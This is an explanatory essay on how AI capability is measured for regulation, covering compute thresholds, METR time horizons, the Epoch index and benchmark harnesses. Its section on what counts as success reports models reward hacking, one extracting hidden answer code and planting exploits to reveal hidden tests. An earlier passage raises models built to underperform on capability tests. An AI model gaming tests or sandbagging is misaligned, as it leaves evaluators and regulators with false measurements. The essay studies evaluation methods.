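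High inference costs limit some of the danger. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times the inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks, so the model will affect the economy more slowly. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few very good answers, and can afford them. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget a customer can select, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This could work for models that customers reach through the developer's own servers, but nobody can hold users of a downloaded model to the declared budget.

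Developers can also get around a compute threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. The EU guidelines do not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. At DistilBERT's ratio, a student of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though a modern general-purpose student may well need a larger share. Because distillation requires a teacher, it can explain how a capability reaches developers with far less compute, but not how it first appears at the frontier.

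Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. Much of its compute counts towards the legal thresholds, but the same amount of compute does not improve capability equally in reinforcement learning and pre-training. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, around 10²⁶ FLOP, and Ord sees little sign that the model improved much as a result. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training techniques that need little compute can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They also point out that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training, so there is no established curve for pre-training and reinforcement learning compute combined.

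Ranking models by training compute can place a less capable model above a more capable one. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, because the company had put more of its effort into post-training. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues constructed, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The leading models were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so GPT-5 was ahead by roughly a year of progress.

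### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case against them. Better data, fine-tuning and new network designs can make a model more capable without more training compute, and its risk also depends on how people use it and how much safety work has gone into it. A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it instead of reducing risk.

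Cohere's examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and a developer can train a small model on much more of it. Cohere also said that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, which was already wrong for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler noted that one model on the European market had officially passed it by July 2024, and that estimates put several others, including GPT-4, above it.

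Heim and Koessler accept most of the technical objections but argue that a compute threshold should work only as a first filter, to determine which developers have to report to regulators and test their models. The safeguards a model needs should then depend on the test results. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU AI Act largely takes this approach, because a developer above the threshold can still try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

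Capability tests would make a poor first filter. Nobody can run them before the model exists, they take a lot of work, and a developer could build a model to do badly on them while keeping its useful abilities. By contrast, a developer who cuts training compute without changing its methods gives up real capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the 2024 debate over California's first frontier AI bill, adds that without a filter every new model would need expensive testing, which small companies would find hardest to afford.

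Using a compute threshold only as a filter for deciding which models to test is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and little else. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. In 2024, defenders could reply that the most capable models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, since it is more capable than GPT-4.5 but reportedly used less training compute, though this matters little to a filter if both models are above the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 is a more serious problem because it is also highly capable but is estimated to fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as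 their number of users or benchmark results, but someone has to notice the model first.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue more broadly in *The LLM Mirage* that US security officials never properly defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so controlling compute gradually became the goal in itself. Small specialised systems already have military uses. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and a Chinese dataset, Zhousidun, is used to train systems to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. These examples are strong evidence against relying on compute controls for military security in general. They are weaker evidence against the EU and Californian thresholds, which concern general-purpose models and were never likely to cover a target-recognition system.

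After vetoing that first bill, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. They wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which concluded that legislators should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter. Besides algorithmic progress and the shift to inference, the report cited the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data, and large differences in compute between models for text, images and other media. It also noted that compute does not measure how widely people adopt a model. It advised legislators to be ready to replace the metric as well as update the threshold.

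They also cautioned against relying on ordinary measures of company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, nevertheless uses annual revenue to decide which companies must meet its stricter requirements. A small company with a very capable model would be exempt from those requirements, no matter how much compute it had used.

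### Keeping a threshold up to date

Most legislators have set a fixed threshold and given regulators the power to change it, but it is not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower it. The threshold has to fall to keep covering models of the same capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 2.8 × 10²³ after two years. At $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, a training run of that size would cost about $200,000, so the law would cover many universities and start-ups. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated developers manageable, but it would then miss cheaper models that have caught up with earlier frontier systems.

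A rising compute threshold suits a regulator who wants to see new capabilities when they first appear, but tracking a known dangerous capability as it spreads requires a falling one. A falling threshold will eventually cover too many developers to be practical.

A threshold can also move automatically. Heim and Koessler discuss setting it at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model at any time. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a record-setting model would fall below the threshold after about 20 months, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. The rule would also depend on an accurate figure for the largest run, which outsiders often don't have. And one developer's huge but inefficient run would raise the threshold for everyone else.

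*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt training runs that use very large amounts of compute. To keep the compute threshold tied to the same level of capability, it proposes recalibrating the threshold against capability tests. When a model reaches a chosen level of performance with less compute than before, regulators would lower the threshold to match. If the first model to reach that level used 10²⁵ FLOP and a later one needed only 2 × 10²⁴, the threshold would fall to 2 × 10²⁴, or lower with a safety margin.

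This is the most direct fix, because it measures the relation that has changed. But regulators can respond only after somebody has built the more efficient model. They would also need that model's true training compute, a test that its developer had not gamed, and a rule about how much inference compute to allow. They would have to decide whether distilled models count. If they do, the threshold could fall to a level at which developers could reach the capability only by distilling a larger model.

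Some companies' safety policies already use *effective compute*, which multiplies actual training compute by the gain from better methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers have not agreed which performance measure to base it on.

### Calibrating a physical measurement

Nuclear arms control faced a similar problem with a purely physical measurement. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the yield of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a relation between seismic magnitude and yield that they had worked out largely from tests in Nevada.

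The seismometers were accurate, but an explosion of the same size gave a larger reading at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the older, colder rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well. An extra third of a magnitude unit makes an explosion look more than twice as powerful as it was. In the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, partly because of estimates that didn't correct enough for this difference.

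Seismologists gradually corrected the relation by studying the geology. In 1988, the two governments also ran a joint experiment, setting off one explosion at each country's test site with teams from both countries present. Instruments close to each explosion measured its yield independently, so seismologists could compare that measurement with the distant seismic reading. The treaty came into force two years later with new verification rules.

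The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model with well-documented training compute that outsiders can download and test for themselves. Llama 3.1 405B is one, but few leading developers now publish enough for their newest models to qualify. AI regulators would also need new models of this kind regularly, because the compute needed for a given capability may fall tenfold in a year or two, whereas the rock under Semipalatinsk has hardly changed since 1988.

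## Which scales can capability be measured on, and what holds them fixed?

Training compute describes only what went into a model, so measuring what the model can do requires testing it and putting the result on a scale. Percentage scores make a poor scale because 60 percent on one test may be harder to get than 90 percent on another. Researchers have tried four alternatives: human working time, a statistical index built from many tests, problems that nobody has solved, and money.

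### Human working time

The best-known of these scales comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds out how long a skilled person needs for each. It then has a model attempt every task several times. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon.

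METR (2026), a March analysis of the method, gives the equation. The logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

*ln(odds of success) = β × (ln h − ln t)*

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging the equation gives the chance of success, which follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

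*Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*

Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20 percent of those that take 8 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at 30 minutes and 1 to 4 at 480 minutes. The odds are even at the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes, so the model has a two-hour horizon. Between 30 and 120 minutes, the task time increases fourfold and the odds fall fourfold, so β is 1. The curve then predicts that the model will solve 67 percent of one-hour tasks.

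The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

*Horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

In the example, the 80 percent horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes. Real curves can be flatter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour.

METR (2026), a January post by one of the method's main authors, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that it is commonly misread as the length of time a model can work on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, says models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon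 of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How METR obtains the human times

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which would be two hours for attempts of one hour and four hours.

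The testers don't know the project they are working on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who knows the code might be much faster. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes two hours for someone new to the project, and a different group of testers would give a different scale.

Individual times also vary a lot. In METR's March analysis, 80 percent of attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR uses an estimate by a researcher, who may consult an expert. About 80 percent of those estimates were within a factor of four.

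METR relies on such estimates most at the top of the scale, where the leading models are. METR (2026), which announced the enlarged task set Time Horizon 1.1 in January, reports that people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, compared with six of 14 in the previous set. The new tasks extended the scale, but a smaller share of its upper end is now based on measured human time.

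The scale still has a much better external anchor than a developer's own figure, because human working time exists outside the developer's records and METR, not the developer, runs the tests. METR also publishes its data and analysis code, so anyone can redo the statistics. However, it keeps about 85 percent of the tasks private, which makes it difficult for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from timing them again without METR's help.

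### The 16-hour ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can solve and tasks it can't. The Time Horizon 1.1 set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the best models now solve many of the hardest. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Estimates were already imprecise before then, with a confidence interval for Opus 4.6 that ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

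Near the ceiling, the result also depends on how the analyst treats the data. The March analysis includes several alternative treatments. Some of its figures apply to recent models in general, and the table converts them into hours for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's standard method) | 12 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
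| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Fit other plausible curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |
| Pretend the model solved every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |

All of these alternatives give lower estimates, though still within or very close to the confidence interval. Errors in the human times push the standard figure up because the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many that take less time than recorded.

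The last row looks paradoxical because better results shorten the 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can allow for such failures only by sloping gently, which makes it reach 50 percent at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve could be steeper and cross 50 percent at a shorter task length, while the 80 percent horizon would almost double.

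The drop to 7.2 hours on private tasks could be a sign that the developer had trained on the public ones. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of that type, so METR thinks the scores were legitimate. But the case shows that a handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related problem with the older set, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

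Changing the set of tasks also changes past results. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57 percent, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose 55 percent, from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as GPT-4's to almost 60 times as long, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR published both sets of results, so readers can see how the estimates changed, but it could re-estimate only 14 of the original 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

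### What counts as success

The time humans take on a task fixes its length, but doesn't establish whether a model has truly solved it. Models sometimes pass by reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut that the test's author did not intend. METR looks for such cases with software and human reviewers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's raw results implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded the successes that came from reward hacking.

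The problem was worse for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

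| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The usual rule will underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model for finding exploits, a real and potentially dangerous skill but not the one the task was meant to test. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

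METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, so it could not use its own scale to settle whether the model was far ahead of its competitors. It concluded that the model probably was not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which meant that the independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's figures.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6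 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is well above the old 16-hour ceiling. These figures are second-hand, and the lengths of the new tasks are again partly estimates.

The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they are harder to put on METR's scale. A program can check whether code passes a test, but the score for an evaluation design depends on who judges it.

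Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks were too artificial to support conclusions about automating jobs. Software had to be able to score them, none involved working with or competing against others, and few penalised mistakes or required careful use of limited resources. He also criticises METR for taking its human completion times from a small, unrepresentative group. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

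Data from real workplaces support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. The time horizon for work inside OpenAI, measured at an 80 percent success rate, also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This is good evidence against applying METR's hours directly to office work. But the companies collected the data themselves, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. METR's tidy tasks make its scale easier to check but also less realistic.

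### A statistical index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing benchmark scores into one number per model, without timing anyone. It uses the same method as the capability scale from which Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress. Their equation for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is:

*Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The more a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, the gentler its slope.

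This is the same curve that METR uses, with C in place of ln h and D in place of ln t. METR gets difficulties by timing people, whereas the index estimates difficulties and capabilities together from the scores of AI models alone, so nothing outside the benchmark results fixes the index's unit.

The equation depends only on α × (C − D), so many sets of values make identical predictions, and no amount of data could show which set is right. For example, a model with C = 2 has an expected score of 73 percent on a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 1. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10, then adding 100 to each, and dividing every slope by 10 changes these values to C = 120, D = 110 and α = 0.1. The product is still 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the expected score is still 73 percent.

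Someone therefore has to fix two points by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. One way is to assign scores to two reference models. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4 at 1.60, OpenAI's o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If GPT-4 is set to 100 and GPT-5 to 200, o1-mini scores 153. Ho and colleagues instead fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and 1, and the public index uses another range, on which GPT-5 scores about 150. As on any interval scale, these choices do not affect the ranking of models or the relative size of the gaps between them.

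### Carrying the index forward

New models are tested on new benchmarks, so the index needs some models that have been tested on both old and new ones. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Model X scores 73 percent on the old benchmark, which puts its capability at 1. It scores 27 percent on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. Model Y has been tested only on the new benchmark and scores 50 percent, so its capability is also 2. This puts Y on the same scale as models from years earlier.

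Because of this link, past capability estimates can also change. If someone retests X on the new benchmark with better tools and it scores 50 percent, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls from 2 to 1. Y's estimated capability also falls from 2 to 1, level with X, even though nobody has retested Y. Usually many models link two benchmarks, so a single correction changes the estimates much less.

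The data linking models and benchmarks can still be sparse. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 benchmark scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. As stronger models are tested on those benchmarks, the difficulty estimates will change, and so will the capability scores that depend on them.

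Epoch AI decides which benchmarks enter the index and how to treat their flaws. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity version of the index, built from about 15 benchmarks. One of them, ExploitGym, tests whether models can attack software through known weaknesses, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the weaknesses allowed a full attack. Epoch AI therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score, which turns a raw score of 50 percent into 77 percent. It checked that other ceilings of 50 percent or more would not have changed the results. It also had to leave out one test on which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done well, because the available report did not give an average score.

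The method's code is public, so an outsider can repeat the calculation and try other choices. The scores it uses are harder to check because Epoch AI runs only some of the tests itself and takes other results from outside sources, including developers' own reports in the cybersecurity version. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the index also includes any scores that developers have inflated by tuning their models to a benchmark.

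A single number also hides differences between developers' models. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

Still, the index does predict results on METR's scale. Ho and colleagues fitted this relation to some of the models that METR had tested, then checked it on the others:

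*Time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)*

The index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 180 minutes, between METR's earlier estimate of 138 and its later one of 214. This agreement supports both scales, but they are not fully independent, because both measure performance on well-defined tasks with answers that evaluators can check.

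### Problems nobody had solved

Unlike ordinary tests, open problems in mathematics have no known solutions that could leak into a model's training data, and at least some are hard enough that no model will reach the top of the scale soon. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set uses open problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds, many of them still unsolved. The mathematical literature anchors the scale, since a solution counts only if the literature didn't already contain one.

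A proof written in a formal language such as Lean is also unusually easy to verify. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps under fixed rules. Anyone can download the proof and run the same check, so the result doesn't depend on the developer's reputation or a grader's opinion.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind. If the original question concerns positive whole numbers and the formal version accidentally allows zero, a model might prove the statement with a trivial example. A mathematician has to compare the two versions. Someone also has to search the literature, because a problem can remain on a list of open problems long after an obscure paper has solved it. A valid proof also doesn't show how much human help the model had, how many attempts failed, or how much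 inference compute was used.

The number of problems solved has no natural unit either. Some problems are open because generations of mathematicians failed to solve them, and others because hardly anyone tried, so a model that solves three neglected problems isn't necessarily more capable than one that solves a single famous problem. The test is also hard to repeat, because once someone publishes a proof, a later model may have trained on it, and its success on that problem would mean much less. Since the proof can still be checked, solving an open problem is strong evidence that a model can do a particular thing, but counting solved problems is a poor way to track gradual progress.

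### Money

Researchers can use money to put people, AI models and computing power on the same scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement. Models tend to be cheaper for small improvements, but their progress slows as spending rises, so a person is better value above the horizon.

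METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated the work involved by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by asking an AI model. Both estimates were about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

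Six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing and its own operating costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and METR attributed their apparent gains to random variation. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. Estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys a gain of about 1.3 percent. The full $10,000 buys about 4 percent, well above any model's gain.

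The contest anchors the improvement itself well, because anyone with the standard hardware can time the training run. The human cost is much less certain, as METR stresses. It depends on two people's recollections, an AI model's estimate and an assumed wage. At $75 an hour, the same human work would cost half as much and the models' horizons would be shorter. Developers also set their models' prices, so a price cut would lengthen a model's horizon without making it more capable. The results also depend on the starting point, since volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements by March 2026.

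Anthropic's SCONE-Bench uses money to score the more dangerous skill of exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on the Ethereum blockchain. The benchmark, one of the tests in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. In a simulation, models try to find and exploit the contracts' weaknesses, and Anthropic's main measure is the value of the simulated theft. The attacks left a public record, so the benchmark has a basis outside the company.

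But a dollar total can be misleading. If one contract held $10 million and nine others held $10,000 each, a model that broke into only the first would take 99 percent of the money with a 10 percent success rate. Epoch AI's index used the percentage of contracts broken into. That percentage is better for estimating skill, while the dollar total is more relevant to the damage an attacker could cause.

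OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $20 and works 5 percent of the time, one success costs $400 on average. An attacker may consider that cheap, even though a 5 percent success rate looks reassuring. The calculation assumes the attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked, which is true of breaking into a computer but not of most research.

### The argument about the vertical axis

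METR's time horizons, measured in hours, rise along a steep exponential curve, while progress on the ECI over the same years looks much closer to a straight line. The charts differ because the ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon, so relabelling the vertical axis turns one chart into the other. A reader could conclude from the first chart that AI is taking off and from the second that it is improving steadily, and no test result can show which is right. Some critics conclude that no choice of vertical axis for capability is meaningful.

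Hours give strange results when treated as units of capability. METR's estimates were about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On that scale, the gain of about 7 hours between these successive versions was larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The time humans need for a task may grow very quickly with its difficulty, so that a modest gain in skill allows someone to complete much longer tasks.

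The distances between models on the ECI depend on the choice of a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this curve counts increases from 50 to 73 percent, 73 to 88 percent and 88 to 95 percent as equal gains in capability. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which the data only roughly support.

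The choice of tests could make progress appear to accelerate. METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 but 89 days for those since 2024. METR's short and long tasks come from different collections. If the long tasks distinguish between models more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up when the best models reach them. The ECI has a similar weakness, because many benchmarks added around 2024 tested the kind of multi-step reasoning that developers had begun to train for. An acceleration on both scales is therefore weaker evidence that progress has sped up than it seems.

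These objections rule out claims such as "twice as capable" and weaken claims about acceleration. But many useful statements don't depend on distances along the vertical axis. Relabelling the axis doesn't change the date on which a model first reached a given level, as long as the models stay in the same order. Suppose one developer reached a level in January and a competitor matched it in September. The competitor was eight months behind, whether the chart shows hours, index points or the logarithm of either. Calendar time is a ratio scale that anyone can check. The lag depends only on the two models' order on the test, which can be wrong if the test is poor.

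A time horizon can also be read as a prediction of how often a model will succeed at tasks of a given length. That prediction can be accurate or inaccurate even if the time horizon doesn't measure capability in general. A regulator assessing risk can often do without a general scale and ask whether a model can complete a specific dangerous task, at what cost and how reliably.

Comparisons with a trend are less secure than comparisons between two past dates. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Such an estimate relies on extending a straight line beyond the existing data, so it depends on the scale, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose the best models score 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years, and another model released in the third year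 scores 5. A straight line would reach 5 two years later, so the new model is two years ahead. If the scale is relabelled so that each extra point doubles the value, the scores become 2, 4, 8 and 32, and a straight line fitted to the first three puts the same model about eight years ahead.

In the example, the first scale is the better choice because the earlier scores lie exactly on a straight line. Epoch AI can make a similar case for its index if the trend stays close to straight as new models appear. A straight trend would justify using the index for forecasts, but it would not show that each point on the index represents the same amount of capability.

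## What does an independently run test harness fix, and what does it miss?

Most current tests require software that sends the model the task, carries out its actions and stores its notes. This software, together with its prompts, tools and retry rules, is called a harness. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, an independent body, tested it with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other. ARC Prize ran both tests, so the gap came from how the harnesses were built, not from who ran them.

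### How a test produces a score

A score depends on five sets of choices, and a developer can influence all of them.

| Step | What the evaluator decides | How a developer can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which problems count | Train on similar problems, or leave some out |
| Harness | Prompts, tools and memory | Tune these to the test or to its own model |
| Budget | How many tokens, hours or dollars the model may use | Pay for more than competitors do |
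| Attempts | How many tries the model gets, and which one counts | Report the best try |
| Scoring | What counts as success | Train the model to satisfy the scoring program |

Developers who run a test themselves control most of these steps, and their choices differ. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks in which a model repairs real software. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, while OpenAI reported results on 477. A model that solves 80 percent of 477 tasks solves about 382, which would be 76 percent of the full set if it failed the other 23. Anthropic also ran the test without extended reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5 and with it for Opus 4.6, so the difference between their scores partly reflects that setting.

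The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then:

*Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

A model that solves a task in 20 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 67 percent of the time. Both figures are correct, but the second is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked.

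An independent evaluator can test every model the same way and publish its method. ARC Prize started certifying scores because developers and other testers used data and prompts that differed too much for their scores to be compared. But a shared method can still suit some models better than others.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. As the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, ten members of the public tried each game, and the number of actions they needed sets a baseline for every level. A model that completes a level earns:

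*Level score = (human actions / model actions)²*

A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 therefore scores 25 percent. The formula limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, and later levels count for more. The human action counts tie the score to an external measurement, much as human working times do on METR's scale.

Running the games is expensive, so ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Completing the level at that point would score only 4 percent, and the paper describes the loss as negligible. But a model has to complete the levels in order, so one that gets stuck on an early level also can't score on later ones.

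ARC Prize originally planned to give every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. In its early tests, one specialised harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that gains from such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The evidence is less clear than that, because the researchers had designed their harnesses around three other games, so the harness did help on one game they had not targeted.

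Even a simple harness needs a rule about memory. In July 2026, OpenAI complained about ARC Prize's rule in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the official test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

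OpenAI turned on two features from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself, and ARC Prize does not use the public games for official scores. The result is good evidence that memory matters, but it doesn't show that the model was better than Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.2 percent on the official test.

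François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument about memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

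ARC Prize then tested Astra with both its Standard harness and its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, including retained reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

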